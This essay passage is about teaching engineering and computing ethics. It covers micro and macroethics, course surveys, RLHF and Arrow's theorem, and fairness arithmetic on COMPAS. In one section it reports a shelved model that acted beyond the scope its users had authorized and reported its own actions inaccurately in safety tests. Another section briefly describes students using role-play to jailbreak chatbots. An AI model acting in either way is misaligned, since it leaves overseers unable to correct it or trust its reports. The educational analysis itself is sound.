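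Joseph Herkert took up the terms two decades later. He had worked as an electrical engineer on substations and power supply before teaching engineering ethics. *'Where did you get that made up?'*, his essay on his career, explains both terms through his experience. He first encountered microethics when he watched engineers ignore surveying errors, hide mistakes in substation construction to avoid costly changes, and fudge cost estimates to win business. His introduction to macroethics was a short course on nuclear power. In its last session, on public acceptance, the speaker dismissed opponents as fanatics duped by Communists, Ralph Nader and the newsreader Walter Cronkite. A few years later, the speaker's own utility abandoned its unfinished nuclear plant after spending $2.5 billion.

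Herkert set out his scheme in papers from 2001 and 2005, and *Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies* (Herkert, 2004) gives a compact version. It divides engineering ethics into three frames of reference: individual, professional and social. The individual frame belongs to microethics and the social frame to macroethics. The professional frame includes both, since how engineers treat each other is a matter of microethics and the profession's collective obligations to society are a matter of macroethics.

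Herkert wanted teachers to cover both individual and collective responsibility, and complained that most had stopped at the first. He quotes Langdon Winner, whose essay on the politics of artifacts Washington's students read, to argue that an honest life and wise choices are not enough. Engineers also have to help with "defining what the crucial choices are that confront technological society". According to The Scientist's *Engineers consider ethics*, William Wulf, then president of the US National Academy of Engineering, made a similar point at a 2003 symposium, saying that engineering schools, professional societies and workplaces all neglected macroethical issues.

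The philosopher Michael Davis, whom Herkert counts among his harshest critics, thinks the distinction between microethics and macroethics hides the most important part. He puts professional ethics on a middle level between them. In one of his examples, an engineer must decide whether an office printer should print on both sides by default. She makes the decision at her desk, but if she chooses double-sided printing, tens of thousands of people who never touch the settings will use less paper. Her profession's code also gives her a duty to consider the environment, so the case is hard to classify as micro or macro. Davis would drop the word "macroethics" altogether, which seems too strong, because some decisions, such as whether to sign an arms treaty, do not belong to any engineer. But his example shows something that matters a good deal for AI, which is that whether a problem is macroethical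 depends on who has to act, not on how large its effects are.

### What computing teachers taught

In early 2016 Angela Bielefeldt, a civil engineering professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, and her colleagues set out to learn how much American engineering and computing students were taught about individual and collective responsibility. *Macroethics Education in Engineering and Computing Courses* (Bielefeldt, Knight and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot at three institutions. Faculty were unsure what "macroethics" meant, so the team replaced the word with a list of 18 topics, from codes of ethics to poverty.

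The team sent out two versions of the survey. One went to people with a known interest in ethics teaching, including 1,165 invited by name. The other went to 5,106 people who advised student societies, design competitions and research programs, and who were probably more like ordinary faculty. By April 1 the team had 304 responses from the first group and 971 from the second. In the first group, 57 percent thought undergraduates got too little of both kinds, compared with 33 percent in the second.

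*An overview of the microethics and macroethics education of computing students* (2017) compares survey answers from 188 people who taught computing students with those from 1,161 who taught other engineers. Of the computing group, 64 percent taught professional practice, a microethics topic, and 62 percent taught the societal impacts of technology, a macroethics topic. These similar figures don't show much, because both labels are so broad that nearly anything fits under them. Privacy and civil liberties came up in the courses of 48 percent of the computing teachers and 9 percent of the others. Only 32 percent of the computing group thought their undergraduates learned enough about ethics and social impact, and 23 percent thought so of their graduate students.

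The 2016 paper compares six engineering disciplines. Its computer engineering group differs slightly from the later computing group, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Teachers of computer engineers were the most likely to cover privacy, social justice, poverty and military uses. They were the least likely to cover safety, at 37 percent against 72 percent in chemical engineering, and decisions under uncertainty, at 39 percent against 64. Of the topics listed, these two are the closest to what AI safety courses now teach. Chemical engineers presumably learn about disasters as part of design because a badly designed plant can kill many people nearby, but this was not customary in computing in 2016.

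*Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum* (Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 318 American computing educators between December 2022 and April 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Of those who taught ethics, 70 percent covered bias, 64 percent privacy or surveillance, 57 percent diversity and inclusion, 53 percent misinformation and 52 percent access to technology. All five topics mostly concern what systems and companies do to groups of people. The survey also offered cybersecurity as a choice, but the team dropped it from the analysis because it did not fit their definition of an ethics topic. That decision is defensible, but it shows how easily technical safety ends up outside the subject. The respondents were volunteers who answered an email about ethics teaching, so the true shares are probably lower.

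### Where catastrophic risk belongs

Herkert's examples don't settle the matter, either in the 2004 paper's table of issues or in the updated set in the slides for a colloquium talk (Herkert, 2022).

| | Microethics | Macroethics |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Health and safety; bribes and gifts; integrity; fair credit | Sustainable development; product liability; human cloning; nanoscience |
| 2022 | Health and safety; bribes and gifts; integrity of data; fair credit | Sustainable development; genetically modified organisms; dual-use technology; autonomous robots |

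"Health and safety" is on the micro side in both years. In 2022, the macro side includes "dual-use technology" (technology with both peaceful and harmful uses) and "autonomous robots", which roughly match the two worries of AI safety, misuse and loss of control. An AI system that might kill a great many people therefore belongs on both sides.

The argument for macroethics is that no single engineer causes a catastrophe or can prevent one. Hundreds of people build a large model, using methods that thousands of others published, and the harm may come from a stranger who misuses it. If an engineer refuses to work on a dangerous system, her employer can replace her, and if her employer holds back, a competitor may not. It would help to bind all the competitors at once, through measures such as technical standards, agreements between companies or countries, and law.

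I think the second step is the weak one, because it holds for the race as a whole but not for many particular failures.

The case for microethics is that a system fails because of a particular design that particular people approved, as with the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software killed patients in the 1980s. On this view, ordinary duties already apply to catastrophic risk. Members of the IEEE have pledged since 1990 "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment", with no upper limit on the size of the danger. Davis's printer also supports this view, since one person can still make a decision with enormous effects.

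Microethics does not cover the question of how much risk is acceptable. An engineer can report every defect honestly and still have no standing to decide, for everyone else, what chance of disaster a useful product justifies. That decision is macroethical by any definition, including Davis's.

Safety courses mostly do neither, and instead treat catastrophic risk as a research problem and then as a choice of career. Lamparth points his Stanford students toward conference papers as models for their projects, and an early version of Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum covered careers in alignment in its final week. On this approach, the responsible thing to do is to work on the problem. That is an individual decision with a collective aim, and it has no obvious place in Herkert's lists, which don't cover which job to take. Tech ethics teachers could well borrow the approach, since choosing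 an employer may be the most consequential ethical decision a computing graduate makes. But it offers little to students who will spend their careers on ordinary product teams, and it leaves out the professional frame almost entirely.

Catastrophic risk is probably best sorted by who has to act, which is likely to change as a case unfolds.

### One shelved model in three frames

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was meant to carry out more complex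 tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorized and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

Neither failing is a catastrophe, but safety researchers worry about the combination of the two in a much more capable system. People cannot easily supervise a system that both oversteps and reports its actions inaccurately. They can correct one that oversteps if it reports what it did, and they can tolerate some inaccurate reports from one that never oversteps.

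In the individual frame, the case starts with whoever ran the tests. The News International reports that researchers raised the concerns, and a class can imagine the details. Suppose a researcher finds, a few weeks before launch, that the new model oversteps more often than the old one. She owes the people who will decide an accurate, plain report of the results, including the tests on which the model did well, and an account of how far she trusts the test. Herkert's slides pose a similar puzzle, in which students must say whether a surveyor should disclose an error he made on the boundary between two farms. In both cases, the person who did the measuring knows something that the people affected do not. But unlike the farmers, who can hire another surveyor, the public cannot rerun a test on a model that nobody outside the company has.

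Because OpenAI listened, the real event is a fairly easy exercise. The exercise is harder if the company launches anyway. Engineers who go public have been demoted, dismissed and blacklisted, as Herkert points out, and many writers on the subject think it unreasonable to expect them to be "moral heroes".

So a professional body owes those engineers support, but the record of such support is poor. The IEEE set up an ethics hotline in 1996, and callers asked about falsified quality tests and design flaws that could endanger the public. The society's executive committee suspended the hotline in 1997, after less than a year, and rejected its own task force's recommendation to bring it back. By 2001 the by-laws barred the ethics committee from advising individuals, although the code of ethics still committed members to support colleagues who followed it. Opponents of the hotline cited legal liability,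 and some feared that the IEEE would end up mediating between members and their employers, many of which encourage their staff to take part in the society and pay for them to do so.

An AI researcher has even less institutional support, since she needs no license to practice and may belong to no society. A professional body could still help her by setting the standard a model must meet. Jain described both results by comparison with the previous model. If that were the only standard, a new model exactly as deceptive as the last one would pass, and developers could release one slightly flawed model after another. Civil engineers do not judge a bridge by whether it is worse than the previous one. In 2017 Herkert helped the IEEE add "intelligent systems" to its code, which gives members a duty to think about such systems but sets no numerical standard.

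The social frame is about who should make the decision. OpenAI made it, and also stood to earn money from the launch. If OpenAI later releases a successor, citizens will want to know what has changed and who outside the company has examined it. A government should provide roughly what the company cannot: a limit that its competitors must also respect, access to test results for someone without a stake in the launch, and a rule about who pays if a released model does harm. That rule is product liability, which Herkert placed on the macro side in 2004.

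Governments also owe the public a say, which experts tend to forget. Herkert found that when engineering societies took up sustainable development in the 1990s, they weighed economic growth against the environment and left out the question of who gets what. One founder of an international engineering partnership even presented engineers as the best judges of all the knowledge involved. The societies did not include social sustainability in a joint statement until about 2002. AI companies that set their own limits in private could easily make the same mistake and have less time to correct it.

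### Students who feel powerless

Collective problems can leave students feeling that nothing they do matters, which is an old worry. When Herkert taught composition in the early 1970s, he noticed that his students were in awe of technology but also felt alienated from it. More recently, an aerospace graduate in University of Colorado Boulder's *A Call to Contemplate Curriculum* described learning about the military-industrial complex in a second-year class on the ethics of the industry. She decided she would rather work on climate monitoring, but she found no openings and began to lose sight of why she had chosen the degree.

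One student's case is not enough to blame macroethics for this. Barkhuff and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 128 computing and engineering students whose sense of social responsibility stayed flat through college, and other research in which engineering students' concern for public welfare fell. Most of those students had probably seen little macroethics. But awareness is of little use to students who have no way to act on it, and Barkhuff and colleagues also found that teachers ranked awareness of computing's good and bad effects as the most important of six learning outcomes.

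The tech ethics tradition has a better reply than it usually gets credit for. Herkert observed that professional societies were bolder on large public questions than in defending individual members. He reasoned partly that many societies can act together on a public question, which offsets the influence of any one company, and that such a question affects every member. If he is right, an engineer alone with a bad test result may have less power than a profession addressing a public question. Herkert acknowledges that public statements also improve the profession's image, and a cynic would say that this is why they are easy to make. Washington's CSE 480 cites Herkert for its view of ethics as both personal and societal, according to the University of Washington. The "citizen" part of its project responds to the same worry by requiring students to say who should change what, rather than only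 that things are bad.

Safety teachers reply that the big problem is made up of small ones, and that a student can solve one of these in a term. For example, a student with access to a language model can give it a task with a clear limit, log what it does, and compare the log with the model's own report. This is a real but tiny version of the GPT-6.1 Astra tests, which stopped a product launch. The exercise gives students agency that a seminar rarely does. But it favors those who can program, and the students who build the test have no say in what a company does with the result, which brings the class back to the IEEE hotline.

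The Boulder lesson suggests that students can handle more of this material than teachers fear. They chose a topic from orbital debris, space mining and the military-industrial complex, and worked out their own values before arguing. One of their criticisms was that the lesson was too short.

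## The engineer's ethics and the machine's values

After GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests, people at OpenAI faced two questions, both of which computing courses call ethics. The first, about how engineers should behave, was whether to report the results and go ahead with the launch. The second, about the machine, was what the model should do when a user's instructions don't cover a situation, and how to train it to do that.

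A student can learn a lot about engineers' ethics and nothing about machines' values, or the reverse. She may know the ACM's code of ethics but not how a chatbot comes to refuse a request, or she may be able to train a reward model without ever having heard that she has a duty to report a dangerous one. "Values" is a loose word for what training produces in a machine. Here it means a stable pattern in what a system does, such as declining to help with a crime, whether or not the system cares about anything.

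### An engineer's duties

An engineer at a chatbot company might notice in the logs that the chatbot is coaching people with eating disorders through long fasts. The ACM's current code (2018) covers her situation fairly well. It makes the public good the primary consideration and obliges computing professionals to report signs of risks that might lead to harm. If her managers do nothing, she may have to "blow the whistle", though she should check the facts first, because "capricious or misguided" reports can also do harm. She should normally keep company data confidential unless they are evidence that someone has broken the law or the code, and even then she should show them only to the appropriate authorities. If a company rule forbids her to speak up, she should consider challenging it through the usual channels before breaking it, and she must accept responsibility if she does break it.

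The code also calls for extraordinary care with machine learning systems, and for frequent reassessment of any system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), companies and their staff should not market some products whose harms they cannot reduce. So refusing to ship the chatbot is an option, at least in principle. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* quotes a young programmer who said of the code, "Now I know what to tell my boss". That is useful, but only ACM members have to commit to the code, and the boss may not be a member.

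Teachers usually teach the code through cases. Don Gotterbarn and Marty Wolf, who co-chaired the ACM's ethics committee, suggest that readers think of a recent project, use the code to find people and obligations they had overlooked, and work out how the project could have done more good. Students then defend a position in writing or discussion. A good answer to the fasting case would identify who is at risk, recognize that confidentiality conflicts with the duty to report, and justify a course of action, so two students could reach opposite conclusions and both do well.

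### From human judgments to a trained model

The ACM warns that its code of ethics is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and relies on readers to use their own judgment. A developer who wants a chatbot to handle questions about fasting properly has to turn judgment into something a computer can optimize.

The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The system writes several answers to the same prompt, and human raters look at two at a time and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score *r*, so that answers the raters preferred score higher. The link between scores and choices is usually a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

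P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) ÷ (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. With a gap of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, it predicts that two raters in three will choose the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 2, it predicts that 88 percent will.

Developers choose the scores that give the lowest total penalty across all the votes. Micha, in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, gives the penalty for a vote for A over B as ln(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r is an answer's score. The penalty is small if A scores well above B and large if the vote contradicts the scores. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well, usually with a second penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its original behavior.

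In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume a "ground-truth" reward. On that assumption, there is one right set of scores, and disagreement among raters is noise in measuring it. This is reasonable for arithmetic, where a rater who prefers the wrong sum has made a mistake, but much less reasonable for a question about how far to respect a stranger's choices about her own body.

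Some developers write the values down instead. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the human input is a list of principles. A model drafts an answer, criticizes it against one of the principles and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the improved drafts. A model, rather than human raters, then compares pairs of answers using the same principles. Companies also publish longer specifications of how their models should behave, and one MIT course uses these in class.

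Written principles are easier to read and argue with than a file of votes. But they conflict, as the ACM's do. "Respect the user's choices" and "avoid harm" lead to different answers on fasting, and someone still has to decide which prevails. Some courses give the subject little class time. Li's *AI Alignment, Safety & Secure-by-Design*, a class of about two and a half hours in a computer security course, spends 25 minutes on value specification and 30 on constitutional AI.

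### Three raters in a circle

Suppose a user asks the chatbot how to fast for five days, and it could answer in one of three ways. Answer A declines, B explains how but adds a warning, and C explains how without comment. Priya, who once had an eating disorder, ranks them A, B, C. Tom thinks adults should get the information, preferably with a warning, so he ranks them B, C, A. Lena wants the information but hates lectures so much that she would rather get a refusal than a warning, so she ranks them C, A, B.

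None of them is confused, but their votes go around in a circle.

| Pair | Who prefers the first answer | Share of votes | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Priya and Lena | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B over C | Priya and Tom | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| C over A | Tom and Lena | 2/3 | 1/2 |

No scores can reproduce these votes. To match the first row, A has to score 0.69 above B, and to match the second, B has to score 0.69 above C. That puts A 1.39 above C, so the formula predicts that 80 percent of raters prefer A to C, but only Priya does.

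The scores with the lowest total penalty are all equal, because the best fit predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer had. Each pair gets three votes, so each answer takes part in six votes, and it wins three of them. The formula therefore predicts an even split for every pair, even though every pair split two to one.

Training on these scores would not change how the chatbot answers the fasting question. The scores would have been the same if all three raters had not cared and had tossed coins, so someone who looked only at the reward model could not tell moral disagreement from indifference.

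A reward model learns from many thousands of prompts, but few raters rank three answers to the same one, so a developer may never see a circle in their preferences even if it is there. On most prompts, raters probably agree well enough for the method to work. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) examines why the method succeeds in practice despite these flaws. The problem is likely to be worst on prompts about contested moral questions, which are the ones an ethics class would pick.

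### Arrow's theorem and Roth's course

The problem extends beyond these three raters. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet a short list of modest conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. The order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C. And no one person's ranking may always determine the collective one.

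Majority voting on each pair meets all of these except that it does not always produce a ranking. A reward model always does, because scores can always be put in order, so it has to break one of the other demands. In an example from the textbook chapter *Social Choice*, 45 students vote on exam topics. A beats B 29 to 16, B beats C 34 to 11, and C beats A 27 to 18. Scores fitted to these votes rank the topics by total votes won, which are 50 for B, 47 for A and 38 for C. B comes first, although nearly two thirds of the students prefer A to B. Without topic C on the list, A would have won. Similarly, whether raters saw a third answer can change which of the other two a chatbot learns to give.

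This is the order that the Borda count produces. Procaccia (2021) teaches it as a points system in the Harvard lecture *Social Choice*. With three options, a voter's favorite gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF coincides with the Borda count when raters differ and nothing ties the system to its original behavior. They match a newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, to a different voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other answer would beat its picks by majority vote on average.

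In the exam vote, the lottery would pick A 51 percent of the time, C 29 percent and B 20 percent. B is therefore the least likely pick under the lottery, though it wins under the Borda count with the same votes. In the fasting example, each answer has a one-third chance, which respects the disagreement but means that one user in three gets a refusal by luck. The data don't show which method is better.

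Aaron Roth teaches this material in *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania that runs from August 25 to December 7, 2026. The course starts with RLHF as social aggregation, then covers cycles, Arrow's theorem, and a result by the economist John Harsanyi. Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, but if we also know how strongly each person feels, Harsanyi's reasoning leads to adding up everyone's satisfaction, with a weight for each person. This avoids cycles but raises the hard questions of how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's and who sets the weights. Later units cover maximal lotteries, games in which a machine decides whether to let people switch it off, and competition between AI providers.

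Roth's outline does not list professional conduct as a topic, but he and Michael Kearns wrote *The Ethical Algorithm*, a book about building privacy and fairness into software. Roth's course shares its number, CIS 7000, with SNF Paideia's *Algorithmic Justice*, a Penn seminar in which students read and discuss work on tech ethics, design justice and fairness.

Courses like Roth's are becoming easier to find. Doctoral students in Northwestern University's *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment* present recent papers and try to extend them in research projects, and the course counts as a technical elective. The plan for *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, allows 20 minutes for Arrow's theorem and a related result on tactical voting, then 10 minutes for what they mean for alignment. Such courses assess students on proofs, code or research, where a student can be plainly wrong.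 That is an advantage over the essay on the fasting chatbot, but a student can prove that no perfect rule exists without saying which imperfect rule she would use.

### What students learned by breaking a chatbot

James Weichert, who teaches Washington's CSE 480, has tried to connect the two subjects from the ethics side. *The AI Policy Module* (Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues, 2025) describes three 75-minute lectures in a required ethics course for graduate students in computer science. Students debate Winner's essay on the politics of artifacts, study bias in facial recognition, hiring and criminal sentencing software, and then turn to policy. Weichert and colleagues define policy as normative preferences that an institution enforces within its jurisdiction, so a company's rules for its chatbot are policy just as a law is.

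In the assignment that follows, groups of two or three either choose an ethical principle and tune an unaligned model to respect it, or jailbreak a model that its developers have already aligned. Each group must then propose a policy to prevent the harm.

All 18 groups chose to jailbreak. Fourteen worked on ChatGPT, two on Microsoft's Copilot, and one each on DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude. Eight groups tried to elicit explicit language and five tried to elicit advice on illegal activities. The groups used simple methods, such as role-play, and not all of them succeeded. Some students were surprised at how hard it was and others at how easy. In one case ChatGPT's interface removed the students' message but the model answered it anyway, which shows that a product can have two safeguards that don't work together.

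Weichert and colleagues infer from the students' choice of assignment option that alignment is much harder than jailbreaking. It probably is, but the choice is weak evidence. A jailbreak needs only a web browser and is more fun, and the teachers graded the assignment on completion, so no group had a reason to take the harder option. Weichert and colleagues now think an ethics course should either give students a prepared notebook and an open model for the alignment option or drop it.

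In their policy proposals, many groups wrote little more than that the model should not produce the response. Others named mechanisms, including a filter for forbidden answers, training on attacks, and training the model to recognize a user's intent. The teachers had hoped for more mechanisms, and they blame their own vague instructions.

Students rated the same 14 statements on a five-point scale before and after the module. Average agreement changed by a statistically significant amount on six of them.

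| Statement, shortened | Before (44 students) | After (30 students) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about the ethical impact of current AI | 3.66 | 4.10 | 0.016 |
| Government regulates AI adequately now | 2.41 | 2.67 | 0.047 |
| Users need more protection | 3.82 | 4.23 | 0.003 |
| Society needs more protection | 3.95 | 4.33 | 0.0005 |
| I follow, or will follow, news about regulation | 3.11 | 3.67 | 0.025 |
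| I can hold a robust discussion about AI regulation | 3.50 | 3.80 | 0.014 |

The results are modest and a little strange, since students came out wanting more protection but also slightly more inclined to think that present regulation is adequate. The largest rise was in following the news, but it seems to compare students' habits before the module with their intentions after it, and people usually intend to do more than they do. The p-values are probably too small, because Weichert and colleagues treated the earlier average as exact when they compared the later answers with it. The study had no comparison group, and 14 fewer students answered the second survey than the first.

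The table also omits two important statements. Students' confidence in applying ethical principles to their own AI work and in implementing AI policies did not change significantly. They became more confident about discussing regulation, which three lectures can plausibly achieve. They found the assignment interesting, rating it 4.25, and it showed them that a model's values are tendencies that a user can sometimes override by prompting. But jailbreaking tests whether a model keeps its values when users try to override them, and no group had to decide what those values should be or whose values the model should have.

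### Who should set the values

Many teachers treat that decision as outside their subject. The description of the Princeton seminar *AI Safety & Alignment* (Henderson, 2025) refers to aligning a system with its builder's intention. Stanford University's *Aligning Superintelligence* lists the aggregation of conflicting human preferences, biased products and the governance of society as topics it will not cover. A reasonable argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably pursue anyone's goals, that solving this problem for one person would be useful to everybody, and that a ten-week course doesn't have time to cover moral philosophy as well.

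Some of the material is also technical. An ethics student who doesn't know the mathematics would not guess that a reward model can turn three firm opinions into a tie, or that adding a third answer can reverse the ranking of the other two. If she demanded that developers "listen to everyone", a developer could truthfully reply that everyone had voted, without addressing either problem.

But the technical view has a gap, because engineers whose courses leave out aggregation still do it at work. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that many machine learning systems already aggregate people's preferences into collective decisions, often with no explicit scrutiny of the values involved. Choosing the Borda count over a lottery is a moral choice, like choosing between two fairness conditions, even if the engineer only accepts a software library's default.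 Some departments already count similar courses as ethics. The University of Pennsylvania's *Ethical Algorithm Design*, which is assessed through quizzes, code, homework and exams, meets the engineering school's ethics requirement for several degrees.

Engineers with ethics training shouldn't necessarily make this choice just because it is called an ethics topic. A few hundred employees of one company have no special standing to decide how a chatbot should treat a billion people, however well they reason. The company also has a financial interest in the choice, since a chatbot that pleases its users may sell better than one that refuses them.

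People sometimes cite Arrow's theorem as a reason not to ask society what values AI should have. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Reddy describes Abhilash Mishra's version of this argument. Mishra holds that because no rule can build a full set of rational social preferences from individual ones, developers cannot reliably identify what society wants and should instead align more specialized systems with narrower goals. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit reply that the theorem does not rule out partial success. Their reply seems right, since parliaments, juries and exam committees face the same limit, and we don't treat it as a reason to let engineers decide in their place. Arnosti and Taggart (2026) also note that recent voting theory has moved from impossibility results to positive ones, with maximal lotteries among the main tools.

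A public process cannot offer a perfect formula either, but it can give the people affected a say, publish the reasons, and change the rule when it turns out badly. Engineers are still needed to explain what each rule does, since a citizens' panel that chose "majority wins" would not otherwise know that majority voting can rank the options in a circle. MIT's *AI Alignment* divides the subject in roughly this way, drawing on both political theory and computer science and covering democratic input. This seems a better model than leaving the whole subject to an ethics seminar or a machine learning class, though it needs a teacher, or a pair of teachers, who can cover both fields.

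### How each depends on the other

Under the ACM's code of ethics, when the interests of groups conflict, professionals should give more attention and priority to the needs of the less advantaged. An ordinary reward model does not include this principle, since RLHF in its basic form gives every preference judgment the same weight.

In the fasting example, an engineer who took the principle seriously might count Priya's votes twice, on the grounds that people with a history of eating disorders have the most to lose. Each pair then gets four votes. A wins five in total, B wins four and C wins three, so the fitted order is A, B, C, which is Priya's ranking. Doubling Tom's or Lena's votes instead would produce Tom's or Lena's ranking. Doubling one person's votes is enough to decide the order, and that decision would appear in the code as a single number. Nobody outside the team would see it unless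 a team member disclosed it.

The machine's values depend on how honest and careful its engineers are. The ACM expects engineers to fully disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties. One limitation here is that a reward model can give two responses equal scores even when people prefer one of them two to one. An engineer who reports only that the model fits the data as well as possible is telling the truth but leaving out this limitation. She needs to understand the mathematics to disclose it, which is a good reason to teach Bradley–Terry scores even to students who will never do alignment research.

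The dependence also runs the other way, because an engineer's duties change when her product makes decisions that people used to make. A pharmacist can refuse to sell something to a customer he thinks is in danger. If a chatbot answers the customer instead, there may be no pharmacist involved, and any refusal then depends on how the developers trained the chatbot months earlier. So besides deciding what work she herself will refuse, the engineer now decides in advance what the machine will refuse to do for customers she will never meet.

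Whistleblowing shows why it is risky to put the ACM's code into a machine's list of principles and have one ethics for both engineers and machines. Suppose a chatbot that sorts a company's files finds what looks like fraud. A human professional would have a duty to report the risk, but the ACM expects her to assess the situation carefully first, try the proper channels, and answer for what she does. The chatbot may have seen one folder out of hundreds, and if it accuses an innocent accountant, it can't lose its job or make an apology that involves any sacrifice. In *Alignment*, a Stanford lecture, Moore and Gottlieb ask students whether aligning AI will end up making a moral agent. Until someone shows convincingly that it will, developers have to decide when the chatbot should raise an alarm, and they have to answer for any false accusation it makes.

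## Courses on trustworthy machine learning

Courses on trustworthy machine learning cover the technical study of fairness, privacy, robustness, explanation and, lately, alignment. They teach students to restate a moral worry, such as "this model is unfair to women", as a quantity that a program can compute from the model's outputs. An engineer responsible for a chatbot would similarly want to measure how often it makes false accusations. Students measure the quantity, change the model until the number improves, and work out how much the change reduced accuracy or worsened some other property.

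Boston University's *CS 391B* (2025) is a course on responsible AI that Mark Bun taught to advanced undergraduates in fall 2025. Students need probability, algorithms and some machine learning before they enroll. Homework, a mix of mathematics, programming and what Bun calls "sociotechnical writing", counts for 55 percent of the grade, and two in-class tests count for 30.

Bun's topics are typical, but few courses cover all five units. The table compares CS 391B with four other courses. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *CSCI 6962/4180 Trustworthy Machine Learning, Fall 2025* (2025) is a seminar, and the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4270/5270* (2026) is a lecture course with proofs and coding. The University of Maryland's *Selected Topics in Information Processing; Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026) is for graduate students, and Columbia University's *W4710* is an undergraduate lecture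 course on ethical and responsible AI.

| Course | Fairness | Privacy | Robustness | Explanation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University | 7 classes | 4 classes | not listed | 9 classes | 2 classes |
| RPI | listed | listed | listed | not listed | listed |
| University of Pennsylvania | not listed | not listed | listed | listed | listed |
| University of Maryland | listed | not listed | listed | listed | listed |
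| Columbia University | listed | listed | not listed | listed | not listed |

The Maryland and Columbia rows come from catalog paragraphs, so a gap there may only mean that somebody kept the paragraph short.

### Fairness, worked with numbers

The loan example earlier showed a conflict between equal approval rates and equal error rates. A more famous conflict, which can be shown with only arithmetic, is between making warnings equally reliable for every group and giving every group the same rate of false warnings.

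Suppose a county court uses a tool to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again within two years. The tool scores 1,000 people from the north of the county and 1,000 from the south. Police later rearrest 500 of the northerners and 200 of the southerners. The tool's *precision*, the share of flagged people who are rearrested, is 0.8 in both places. Its *recall*, the share of rearrested people it had flagged, is 0.6 in both, so the tool seems fair.

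In the north, it correctly flagged 300 of the 500. Its precision was 0.8, so it must have flagged 375 people in all, 75 of them wrongly. Those 75 are 15 percent of the 500 northerners who stayed out of trouble, and that share is the *false positive rate*. In the south, 120 of its 150 flags were correct, so it wrongly flagged 30 of the 800 people who stayed out of trouble, or 3.75 percent. Among people who stay out of trouble, northerners are therefore four times as likely as southerners to be wrongly flagged.

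The gap follows from a formula that holds for any such tool. If *p* is the share of a group whom police rearrest (its *base rate*), then

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

For the north this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6, and for the south 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6. Only *p* differs. A designer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else:

| What the designer keeps equal | Precision, north and south | Recall, north and south | False positive rate, north and south |
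|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 80%, 80% | 60%, 60% | 15%, 3.75% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 80%, 80% | 15%, 60% | 3.75%, 3.75% |
| Recall and false positive rate | 80%, 50% | 60%, 60% | 15%, 15% |

In the middle row, the tool flags only 75 of the 500 northerners whom police later rearrest. In the bottom row, the designer achieves equality by flagging 90 more innocent southerners, which helps nobody. Other combinations are possible with real tools, but none makes all three columns equal.

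This arithmetic became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scored defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Some American courts consulted the scores in bail and sentencing decisions. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published "Machine Bias", which Bun assigns in the second class of his course. They compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among those who were not, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

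Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a rating meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants faced new charges.

Both sides' figures were correct. Over the two years, 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants faced new charges. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician then at Carnegie Mellon, showed in 2017 that when two groups' base rates differ in this way, an imperfect tool that is equally precise for both groups cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal recall. Jon Kleinberg and two co-authors had independently proved a similar result for risk scores.

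The theorem explains less of the disparity in COMPAS's errors than people sometimes think. Putting the Black defendants' precision and recall into the formula with the white defendants' base rate gives a false positive rate of about 27 percent, so unequal base rates would have produced most of the gap in false positive rates even with the same precision and recall for both groups. But no theorem made the difference in recall unavoidable. COMPAS flagged 72 percent of the Black defendants who faced new charges and only 52 percent of the white defendants who did, so white defendants who reoffended were much more likely to have a low rating.

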